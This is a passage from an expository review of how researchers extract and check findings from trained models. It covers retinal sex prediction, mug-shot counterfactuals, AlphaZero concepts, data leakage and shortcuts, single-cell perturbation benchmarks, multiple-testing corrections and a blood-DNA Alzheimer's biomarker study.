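Unlike ophthalmologists, neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. One network trained on about 1.8 million photographs reached an AUROC of 0.97, but according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the features behind this result remain hard to identify.

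Delavari and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUROC on held-out photographs was 0.728 for those from a Vancouver hospital and 0.658 for those from a public collection. The researchers first made attribution maps, which highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. These maps show which regions the network relies on, but not which features of those regions matter. The researchers therefore also used software to change photographs step by step to make the network's "male" or "female" output as strong as possible. The male versions gained vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these images, the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses about measurable differences between male and female eyes.

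They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and then retested nine of them on another 400. Five passed both rounds: in male eyes, the network of vessels has more nodes, more branches and a greater total length, the vessels cover more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc is darker. The second round was needed because male eyes had 15% more branches than female eyes in the first set but only 5% more in the second.

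Some of the five are still doubtful. According to the published table, ten measurements met the criterion in the first round, but one of them, for vessels near the centre of the retina, is missing from the second. The p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. That is defensible because the hypotheses specified a direction, but only three of the five would have passed the second round with two-sided tests.

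Delavari and colleagues then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw a male and a female retina side by side and picked the male one. They did 100 trials without feedback, trained for about 15 minutes, and did another 100 trials. The training consisted of a short presentation about the signs, followed by 50 practice trials with feedback. The table gives the share of correct answers:

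| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than guessing. Afterwards, both did about as well as the network had on the public collection, but worse than it had on the hospital's photographs. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the groups' scores and the network's AUROC both measure performance on pairs of one positive and one negative case.

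The experiment had no group that practised without being taught the five signs. Both groups received the same training, so comparing them shows that medical experience didn't help, but doesn't show how much the signs did. The signs may be too weak to explain the whole improvement. If a measurement is normally distributed in each sex, with averages *d* standard deviations apart, someone who could read it perfectly would choose correctly in a fraction Φ(*d*/√2) of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The strongest sign in the 400 photographs was the number of nodes, with *d* = 0.30, which gives 58%. All five signs together would give about 65% if they were independent, but three of them describe the same network of vessels.

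The participants averaged 66%, even though nobody can count hundreds of nodes at a glance. Perhaps the test photographs showed the signs unusually clearly, or perhaps the feedback taught people something not on the list. A group that did the 50 practice trials without the presentation would help separate these explanations. Delavari and colleagues do not say whether the final test used new pairs of photographs.

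It is also uncertain how closely the five signs match what the network uses. Adding vessel-like tubes strengthened the network's "male" output, but the software changed many other things in the same images. The team's earlier preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, reports the same five differences with the same effect sizes, although it used a different network. The effect sizes come from measuring the photographs, so a different network could change them only by changing the list of hypotheses. Both networks may use the same signs, or the researchers' expectations may have shaped the list.

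The signs are also not entirely new. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes earlier work that combined known clinical measurements, such as the paths of vessels and the color around the optic disc, in a logistic regression. The regression's AUROC for young adults was 0.779, higher than the network's, though the two were tested on different people. Delavari and colleagues criticize this work for testing about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for multiple comparisons.

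Stronger networks probably use signs that nobody has yet extracted. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reports a network with an AUROC of 0.93. On photographs from another clinic, it predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. This suggests that the network uses information from the fovea, which none of the five signs involves.

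### Pairs of faces and the judges' decisions

Delavari and colleagues interpreted the altered images themselves. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, warn that researchers who do this may see whatever they are inclined to see, as people do in inkblots. They call this the "Rorschach test problem". In their own study, they avoided it by asking other people what they saw.

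Ludwig and Mullainathan studied how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial, a decision that by law should depend on the risk a defendant poses. They trained a network to predict the judge's decision, rather than the defendant's future behavior, from the defendant's mug shot alone. The quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of being jailed were 20.4 percentage points more likely to be jailed than the quarter with the lowest, while the difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively attribute the influence of faces to errors by judges.

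Age, sex, race, skin color and traits from earlier psychology research, such as how trustworthy a face looks, together explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. The researchers made counterfactual images to find out what else the network had learned. These are versions of a face that are as similar as possible except in the features that change the prediction. Comparing real faces would not work well, because any two people differ in many ways unrelated to the decision.

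### How a generator makes counterfactual images

Researchers could change a photograph's pixels directly, but this might produce only an adversarial example, from which people would learn nothing. A generative model helps to keep the image realistic. It is a network G, trained on many images, that turns a list of numbers z into a new image. The usual method is to find a z that reproduces the photograph and then to change it step by step:

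new z = old z + η × gradient of f(G(z))

Here f is the network under study and η is again the step size. The update resembles the one that adjusts the starting state of a weather forecast, but it raises a score instead of lowering an error. Subtracting the gradient lowers the score and gives the other image of the pair.

The generator can introduce differences that the network never used. Suppose that f depends only on how well groomed a person looks, and that z has just two numbers:

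grooming = z₁

brightness = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

Brightness depends on z₁ because, in the photographs used to train the generator, well-groomed people tended to stand in better light. Moving along the gradient changes only z₁. Raising z₁ by 1 improves the grooming by 1 but also brightens the picture by 0.8, so people might name the lighting as the difference. Researchers who suspect this can hold brightness constant, but they can do this only for features they have thought of. Raising z₁ by 0.6 and lowering z₂ by 0.8 keeps brightness constant and improves the grooming by 0.6.

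### Naming and checking the difference

Ludwig and Mullainathan showed their pairs to people recruited online, who guessed which face in each pair the network had given a higher predicted chance of jail. Participants earned money for correct answers and received feedback. At first they were right only slightly more than half the time, about as often as when they guessed judges' decisions from real mug shots, but they soon reached nearly 70%.

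This improvement shows that the pairs contain a difference people can learn, but the difference could still come from the generator. When participants described what distinguished the faces, many named how well groomed the person looked. To check this trait in real photographs, a separate group rated mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming. This time people named a wide or heavy face, and that trait also correlated with the predictions.

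Both traits predicted the judges' actual decisions, even after the researchers controlled for demographics and the facial traits known from psychology. The best-groomed quarter of defendants had a detention rate 5.5 points lower than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter had a rate 7 points lower than the least heavy-faced. People working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known that either trait predicted these decisions. The gap for the network's own predictions was much larger, at 20.4 points, so the network has probably learned more about faces than these two names convey.

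Checking the traits on real photographs makes it much less likely that the generator invented them. It doesn't prove that the network uses them, because a trait that often accompanies the cue the network does use would also correlate with the predictions. If well-groomed defendants stood in better light, for example, ratings of the lighting would pass the same test.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment in which people made pretend detention decisions. Participants saw a criminal record beside a mug shot that the software had altered at random to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. They were more likely to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than a correlation in court records. However, the participants were not judges, and the altered images could also differ in unintended ways. Ludwig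 and Mullainathan do not claim to have shown that the traits cause judges' decisions.

### New concepts from a chess program

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, preprint 2023, journal version 2025) is the chess study mentioned earlier, which taught grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero. It is useful here because of how it selected what to teach, although chess positions aren't scientific data and AlphaZero learned by playing against itself to win.

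Schut and colleagues represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations and did not decide in advance which concepts to look for. This gave them far more candidates than anyone could teach, so they applied two filters, which the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes:

- For teachability, they trained a weaker "student" network on example positions for a concept. They kept the concept if the student then agreed with AlphaZero more often in other positions where the concept applied.
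- For novelty, they compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from human games. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better.

Four grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16.

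The study had no control group that practised without seeing the solutions. Any improvement may have come from easier positions in the last set, or from players learning to expect surprising answers and looking harder for odd moves. A better comparison would give a second group of similar players AlphaZero's solutions to positions unrelated to the concepts, then test both groups on the same new positions.

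The teaching consisted of examples, so a player could learn to recognise a concept without being able to state it. Such a concept is harder to check than a named facial trait, which a stranger can rate in new photographs. A biologist using similar filters on a protein model would also usually need a laboratory to test a new idea, whereas a chess program can quickly evaluate one by playing on.

The filters also limit how far the result generalizes to AlphaZero as a whole. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that a student network could learn, so the grandmasters' success provides little information about the concepts that failed this test. Some of those may be noise, and others may be real knowledge that is hard to convey.

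Work on another chess network suggests that the second kind could be common. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift toward alien representations, much as Olah expected of very capable networks. But the deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, so the lower figures don't prove that people couldn't learn what those layers represent.

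### Learning to predict and learning why

People can learn a pattern well enough to make correct predictions without learning what causes it. Someone who knows that male retinas tend to have more vessel branches can guess a patient's sex somewhat better than chance, but does not know whether the difference comes from hormones, body size or something else, possibly even an artifact of how a clinic photographed its patients. Each explanation leads to different expectations for children, older patients and photographs from another hospital.

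Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that scientists can learn from trained models by combining explainability tools with causal reasoning. A teaching experiment can show that a pattern is clear enough for people to use, but not what causes it. Testing that requires changing the supposed cause or finding cases where it changes by itself. If hormones affect the retinal vessels, for example, the number of branches might differ between photographs of the same patients taken before and after hormone treatment.

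## Re-analyses that found leakage, shortcuts and weak baselines

An extraction method can describe a model correctly and still lead to a false discovery, because the model may have learned something other than the phenomenon its developers meant it to learn. Researchers have found such faults by retesting published models, for example on images from other hospitals or against a much simpler method.

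### Leakage

Leakage is information in the training data or inputs that would not be available in a fair test. In the simplest case, an input is a consequence of the outcome being predicted. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, cites a published comment about leakage in research that predicted high blood pressure from health records. A model could predict high blood pressure very well if the records listed drugs for it, because doctors prescribe them to people who already have the condition. Anyone who examined the model would then find these drugs at the top of its list of risk factors.

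Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed leakage across research fields and re-analysed attempts to predict civil war. Filling in missing data is an ordinary preparatory step, but it can leak the answer. For example, a table of countries by year may lack some income figures, and software can fill each gap with a value typical of similar rows. If the software includes the outbreak of war when it judges similarity, a missing figure in a war year becomes the typical income of war years. The model can then recognise those years by their filled-in values, even in the test data if researchers filled the gaps before splitting the table. An extraction might report that a certain income level precedes war, when that figure was calculated using the outbreak of war. To detect the leak, researchers can fill the gaps again using only the training rows and leaving out the outcome, then see how far the accuracy falls.

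Choosing inputs before splitting the data causes a similar problem. If 20 patients each have 1,000 yes-or-no measurements that are just coin flips, about 21 of the measurements will agree with the diagnosis in at least 15 patients by chance. If researchers pick one of these and then set five patients aside as a test, the measurement will be right for at least 75% of those five on average, because they helped to select it. In new patients, it would be right half the time.

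Closely related examples can also leak answers when some are in the training data and others are in the test data. GraphCast's developers split the weather record by date for this reason. In medicine and biology, two photographs of the same patient, or two nearly identical proteins, should both go in the training data or both in the test data.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that such networks relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The networks failed when tested on images from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way developers had collected the training images, which created nearly ideal conditions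 for learning shortcuts.

A simple example shows why ordinary testing doesn't detect this. Suppose half the images come from hospital A, where 90% of the patients have the disease, and half from hospital B, where 10% do. A network that recognises only the hospital, perhaps from lettering in the corner or the contrast of the scanner, is right for 90% of the images. It also scores 90% on held-out images from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, these cues don't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't, so the network does no better than guessing.

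If researchers generated counterfactual images using this network, the edit that turns a healthy X-ray into a "COVID" one might add hospital A's lettering. Most people would notice the lettering, but they could easily mistake a change in contrast for a change in the lungs. Attribution maps can help expose a shortcut if they are reliable, but earlier tests on artificial data showed that they may not be.

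DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough, because the shortcut may work there too. If hospitals tend to X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a network that recognises posture will do well at all of them. A stricter test would compare patients with and without the disease who had the same kind of X-ray, in the same position, at the same hospital. DeGrave and colleagues expect similar problems in CT scans and imaging for other diseases, because developers collected those data in the same way.

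### Predicting a cell's response to a gene change

Even without leakage or shortcuts, a model can seem to have learned a lot if its developers compare it with a weak baseline. This has been part of biologists' arguments about single-cell models since 2024.

A gene's expression is how active it is in a cell, which biologists measure by counting the RNA copies made from it. In a perturbation experiment, they use CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of one gene and measure the expression of thousands of others. A model must predict these measurements for a gene, or a pair of genes, that nobody has yet perturbed. A model that did this well would save laboratory work and might also have learned which genes control which. Foundation models such as scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation learn from millions of cells how genes vary together, and researchers then adapt them to tasks like this one.

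Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other networks. Their first dataset covered 100 genes that biologists had activated one at a time and 124 pairs they had activated together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits. Their main baseline only adds up the two separate effects, on a logarithmic scale:

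expression with A and B = expression with A + expression with B − expression with neither

This formula uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

By definition, the formula cannot predict an interaction, meaning a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. The full dataset contained 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000, and a complex model should be better than the formula at finding them. None of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline can find some interactions because its prediction implies a joint effect smaller than the sum wherever the two separate effects are large. Interactions of this kind were about four times as common as those in which the joint effect was larger than the sum.

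The models' strongest predicted interactions could have led to a false discovery. The same two hemoglobin genes often ranked near the top, across different models and perturbed pairs. Most of the models predicted almost no change in these genes, even though the separate perturbations affected them strongly. A biologist relying on these predictions might have started a study of hemoglobin regulation.

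For single genes that the models had never seen perturbed, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two other baselines. One predicts the average of all the perturbed cells in the training data, whichever gene is involved. The other is a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the measured expression, with one row per measured gene and one column per perturbation. G represents each measured gene with a few numbers, and P does the same for each perturbed gene. W determines how G and P combine, and b is the average. No network consistently beat either baseline on the three datasets.

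The researchers also replaced the linear model's gene matrix, G, with what scGPT and scFoundation had learned about genes. This version beat the average but did not consistently beat the linear model built from the training data alone. The best predictor was a linear model whose perturbation matrix, P, came from perturbations in another cell type. Perturbation data therefore helped more than the far larger collections of ordinary cells used to train scGPT and scFoundation.

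Earlier comparisons had tested the networks against weaker baselines. The linear model in scGPT's own evaluation appears to have predicted no change for every unseen perturbation. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, a study from Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) likewise report that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning methods. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code. For two models, they even filled in the perturbed gene's activity from the test data, a possible leak that could only have helped the models.

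### Attention as a map of gene regulation

Some researchers had tried to extract gene regulation directly from attention weights. If a model draws heavily on one gene when it processes another, the first might control the second. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, checked this idea in Geneformer and scGPT. The main test used experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time. It asked whether Geneformer's attention between that gene and the others predicts which of them change. The table gives the AUROC for two types of cell:

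| Information used | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much the second gene varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple properties of the second gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |

The three properties are the gene's average expression, its variance, and how often the measurement misses it. They contain no information about which gene the biologists suppressed, but they predict well because some genes change after almost any disturbance. Adding attention as a further predictor changed the AUROC by −0.0004 in K562 cells and +0.0001 in RPE1 cells.

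A map of gene regulation drawn from attention could therefore appear to pass an experimental test, because many of a gene's supposed targets would change when biologists turned that gene down. But the same targets would also change if they turned down an unrelated gene. The RPE1 results are especially easy to misread, because attention clearly beats correlation there, and only the comparison with single-gene properties shows that it adds nothing.

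The evidence that attention reflects only co-expression, the tendency of genes' expression levels to rise and fall together, is less conclusive. Attention in late layers matched a database of known gene regulation with an AUROC of 0.75. Kendiukhov reports that correcting for simple expression properties removed about 76% of such a match in one analysis, but elsewhere reports that 97% remained.

Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 attention heads (separate sets of attention weights), out of 324, that best matched known regulation. This lowered the AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Some of the related experiments may have been unable to show an effect. The starting AUROC of 0.704 matches that of attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov measured it there, changes to later layers could not have affected it, and several such changes left it at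 exactly 0.704.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite this study and the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues as evidence that single-cell models do not capture the causes of gene regulation. They conclude that interpretability research is about the model rather than the world. Kendiukhov's conclusion is narrower, because a model can predict well even if its attention does not show which genes regulate which.

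### The dispute over metrics

Supporters of the models replied that the usual measures of accuracy give high scores to the wrong predictions. One common measure is the correlation, across genes, between the predicted and real changes in expression relative to unperturbed cells. Suppose almost any perturbation puts cells under stress, which changes the expression of four genes by 2, 2, −2 and −2. One perturbation also raises the first gene by 1 and lowers the second by 1, so the real changes are 3, 1, −2 and −2. Predicting only the stress response gives a correlation of 0.94, although it misses everything specific to that perturbation.

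Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found such shared changes in real data. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of unperturbed cells, probably because damaged cells stop dividing. On all ten datasets, predicting the average perturbed cell gave a higher correlation for single-gene perturbations than the three published methods they tested. They proposed measuring changes relative to that average instead. In the example, this leaves 1, −1, 0 and 0, so predicting the stress response no longer raises the score. The corrected scores showed that predicting new perturbations is harder than the usual scores suggest, although some methods partly recovered the effects of related groups of genes.

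*A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025*, a researcher's blog post, points out that the average itself contains biologically relevant findings. Someone who extracted a stress response from a network might therefore take it as a sign that the network had learned about a particular gene, even if it had learned only the average.

In *Diversity by Design* (2025), Mejia, Miller and colleagues, most of them from the company Shift Bioscience, identified another problem, which they call signal dilution. Suppose a perturbation changes 10 genes out of 1,000, each by 2 units. A prediction that misses all ten changes but gets the other genes right has an average squared error of 0.04. One that gets all ten right but is off by 0.25 on each of the others has an error of 0.062, so it ranks lower. Mejia and colleagues therefore calculate the error with more weight on the genes that distinguish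 each perturbation. Training a network with this weighted error also improved its predictions. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper, reports similar improvements for several families of models.

Mejia and colleagues also check the measures by randomly dividing the cells from one perturbation into two halves and using one half to predict the other. A sensible measure should give this prediction a high score and the overall average a low one. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint from October 2025, used this kind of check on 13 measures and 14 datasets. Squared error and the correlation with changes from unperturbed cells often failed it. On the measures that passed, deep learning models beat the average, the linear baselines and, in some cases, the sum of two separate effects.

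The comparison with linear models is more important than beating the average, because the measure is designed to give the average a score of zero. A drawback of weighting genes by their measured response is that false positives count for less. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, acknowledge the criticisms of their own measures but also find drawbacks in the alternatives. Testing only the genes that changed leaves out all the negative examples, and they say it is unclear what a good baseline would be for changes relative to the perturbed average.

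Larger datasets have since allowed a better test of the models. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 models. On the dataset of gene pairs, its results were much like the critics'. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell types, some sources of information clearly did better than others. In K562 cells, the best one closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the estimated limit set by experimental error. Cole and colleagues work at GenBio AI, which makes some of the tested models, but its models did not perform best.

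The ten best sources all drew on existing knowledge, such as databases of protein interactions and written descriptions of genes. scGPT and some other models trained on gene expression beat a simple summary of the unperturbed cells, but not these databases. This result is encouraging for prediction but less so for extraction, because much of the useful information was already in a form people can read.

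The newest large comparison, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures and found no single best method. Predicted and measured expression correlated above 0.95 for most datasets, but the agreement was closest when the perturbation had hardly changed the cells. Fine-tuned foundation models tended to predict responses too close to the average and underestimated interactions that strengthen an effect. No method worked consistently on new cell types.

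Researchers have started to adopt the stricter tests. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the measures from *Systema* and includes the average perturbed cell as a baseline. But the argument continues. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a simple method that was competitive with deep models on four datasets, on the related task of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says "the jury is still out". The early claim that deep learning does no better than an average now looks too broad. The evidence that these models have learned how genes regulate each other remains weak, and beating a baseline would not show that they have.

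### Hundreds of thousands of comparisons

Checking each of a sparse autoencoder's 4,096 features against 100 biological concepts takes 409,600 tests. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least that good if the feature and the concept are unrelated. If no feature is related to any concept, researchers who accept every p-value below 0.01 should still expect about 4,096 false matches. The best of these can look very convincing, especially beside a few well-chosen examples. Repeating the search with an autoencoder trained from another seed doubles the opportunities for a false match.

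The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here 0.01 becomes about 0.000000024, which keeps the chance of even one false match below 1%. This is often too strict for a search whose purpose is to produce candidates for further study. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted matches that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

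p ≤ (rank / number of tests) × chosen rate

The procedure then accepts that match and all those ranked above it. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.031 and five above 0.2, and the chosen false discovery rate is 5%. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure accepts four matches. Bonferroni would accept two, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would accept five. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a different method to set a false discovery rate of 5% for their 5,035 gene interactions, so about 250 of them are probably false.

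Multiple-testing corrections work only if the p-values are right. Neighbouring points in a weather model often belong to the same storm, so treating them as independent makes chance matches look much less likely than they are. A tiny p-value can also come from a tiny effect. With a million independent observations, a correlation of 0.006 passes the Bonferroni threshold above, although it accounts for less than 0.004% of the variation.

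Checking against new data is a simpler safeguard. If researchers retest the 4,096 false matches on an independent dataset at the same threshold, about 41 should survive, and none or one should survive a third dataset. The neutrino study used this approach when it divided its events into five sets.

Researchers can also pre-register a test by publishing the feature, concept, dataset and threshold before they see the data, so readers know they did not try hundreds of others first. Kendiukhov did something similar without public registration, choosing layer 13 of Geneformer from brain data before looking at the perturbation results. In that layer, attention predicted no better than correlation. A later search through all 18 layers found that attention had an advantage in layer 15, with a corrected p-value of 0.017. The correction accounted for the number of layers, not for differences between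 kinds of experiment. In experiments that activated genes instead of turning them down, attention did worse than correlation.

### Circular confirmation

A biologist who finds a feature that seems to mark an unknown binding site might look the protein up in a second database, but a matching annotation there may not be independent evidence. Databases often assign annotations because a protein's sequence resembles that of a better-studied relative, and a protein model trained on the same sequences can learn the same resemblance. The model and the database may then agree even if this particular protein has lost the site.

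Checking an annotation against a database that relies on the same resemblance can provide much weaker evidence than a laboratory test. Suppose a proposed annotation has a 50% chance of being right. If a laboratory test confirms 90% of true annotations and 10% of false ones, a positive result would raise that chance to 90%. If the database also confirms 90% of true annotations, but 80% of false ones because it relies on the same resemblance, a positive result would raise the chance only to 53%.

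To detect circularity, researchers have to trace each database entry to its source and repeat the comparison using only entries based on experiments. Kendiukhov did this for gene regulation by keeping the 58% of entries that state whether one gene activates or represses another, a label that requires direct experimental evidence. The average AUROC was 0.682, compared with 0.692 for the full database, so circular entries probably do not explain the full-database result.

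## Tests on new patients and in the laboratory

A new experiment avoids the circularity of checking one database against another, because its result did not exist when researchers trained the model. In medicine, the new evidence often comes from an independent cohort, a group of people from a different study. Laboratory scientists can run a prospective test, in which they commit to a prediction before doing the experiment, such as adding a drug to a dish of bacteria. Goodfire tested a pattern from Pleiades on an independent cohort, and an MIT group tested a network's antibiotic predictions in bacteria and mice.

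### From Pleiades to eleven measurements

Prima Mente trained its Alzheimer's classifier on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The blood contained more than 30 billion DNA fragments. The company kept those from selected regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. The classifier condenses Pleiades' representations of the fragments into one summary per region, then combines those into one summary per person. Its AUROC was 0.82, according to Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146*.

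Goodfire studied the last layer of Pleiades, which supplies the classifier's input. Probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

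A feature that correlates with length may also carry other information. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that fragments with less methylation are generally shorter, so some of the apparent effect of length could come from methylation. Switching off the nine features and measuring the loss of accuracy would show more directly how much the classifier depends on them. Goodfire's customer story *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions that the team removed the main signals to look for weaker ones, but it gives no figures.

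Fragment length is known to be related to how DNA in a cell winds around clusters of proteins called nucleosomes. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 base pairs (letters of double-stranded DNA) wrap around each cluster, and about 20 more are held in place beside it. These proteins protect the DNA from the enzymes that cut it up, and the most common fragment length in blood plasma is about 167 base pairs.

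Goodfire found that Pleiades represents fragments of increasing length along a U-shaped curve, with special points near lengths of 147 and 167. Its report is inconsistent about how the curve bends at these points. The results section says that the curve bends least around 167, but the discussion describes peaks in curvature at both lengths.

Goodfire then tried to replace the classifier with a logistic regression. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. To choose among them, they drew 100 bootstrap samples from the training group, picking people at random with repeats allowed. They kept the 11 inputs that their procedure selected in at least 90 of the samples.

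Bootstrap samples overlap heavily. A sample of 81 drawn from 81 people contains about 51 different people on average, so a pattern that arose by chance in the original group would recur in many of the samples. The 11 measurements therefore needed to be tested on other people.

### The result in 25 people

The test group, from a cohort called OPTIMA, differed from the training group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed the disease. Blood collection or sequencing may also have differed. Goodfire used the same selection procedure to build regressions from two kinds of measurement that earlier studies had proposed, methylation and an estimate of how many fragments came from each cell type.

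| Inputs to the regression | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the earlier kinds of measurement. The estimates support this conclusion but are too imprecise to establish it. The interval for methylation includes 0.5 and extends to 0.79, so methylation could be anywhere from no better than guessing to as good as fragment length.

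Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so the comparison needs an interval for the difference itself, which Goodfire does not report. The published figures allow a rough estimate. The standard errors (the typical sizes of the sampling error) are about 0.10 for length and 0.13 for methylation. If the two errors are independent,

difference = 0.23 ± 1.96 × √(0.10² + 0.13²) = 0.23 ± 0.32

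The interval runs from −0.09 to 0.55, so the data are compatible with methylation being slightly better. Because both regressions ranked the same 25 people, their errors may be correlated, which would narrow the interval. By this estimate, the interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.5. A test group four times as large would halve the interval's width, which should be enough to detect a true difference of 0.23.

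The gain from combining the measurements is even less certain. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08, which is more than the whole improvement from 0.78 to 0.84.

Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and obtained an AUROC of 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). It takes this as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the classifier would also score about 0.5 if it failed because another laboratory had prepared the samples differently. Testing it on Alzheimer's patients, Parkinson's patients and healthy people from one study that handled all the blood samples the same way would distinguish between these explanations.

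### How blood handling can change fragment length

The length of DNA fragments depends partly on how blood is handled after it is drawn. If a tube stands too long before a technician separates the plasma, white blood cells burst and release their own DNA. Liu, Li and colleagues describe how the type of tube, repeated freezing and thawing, and the preparation for sequencing can also affect the measured lengths. *Decoding Glioblastoma Through Liquid Biopsy*, a 2026 review, warns that repeated freezing and thawing degrades fragments shorter than 150 base pairs. That length is close to the nucleosome-core length that Goodfire used as a threshold.

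*Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* reports that DNA fragment lengths differed significantly among seven extraction kits. In 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in plasma processed immediately than in archived plasma. The paper suggests that burst white cells had added longer DNA to the archived samples. But careful handling can avoid this problem. In blood from 23 healthy volunteers, fragment lengths did not differ significantly among three collection protocols, even though one allowed up to 72 hours before processing.

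Researchers don't agree on all of these effects. *Evaluation of automatic cell free DNA extraction metrics* lists 27 studies of blood handling and calls their conclusions somewhat contradictory, since few of them used the same methods.

Sample handling could produce a false biomarker if it differed between patients and controls. If a study processed patients' blood within an hour at a memory clinic but took its control samples from an archive, the patients would seem to have shorter fragments even if the disease had no effect on fragment length. Goodfire's result is in the same direction. Measures of very short fragments were overrepresented among the 11 measures it selected, and Goodfire suggests that truncated fragments are associated with the disease.

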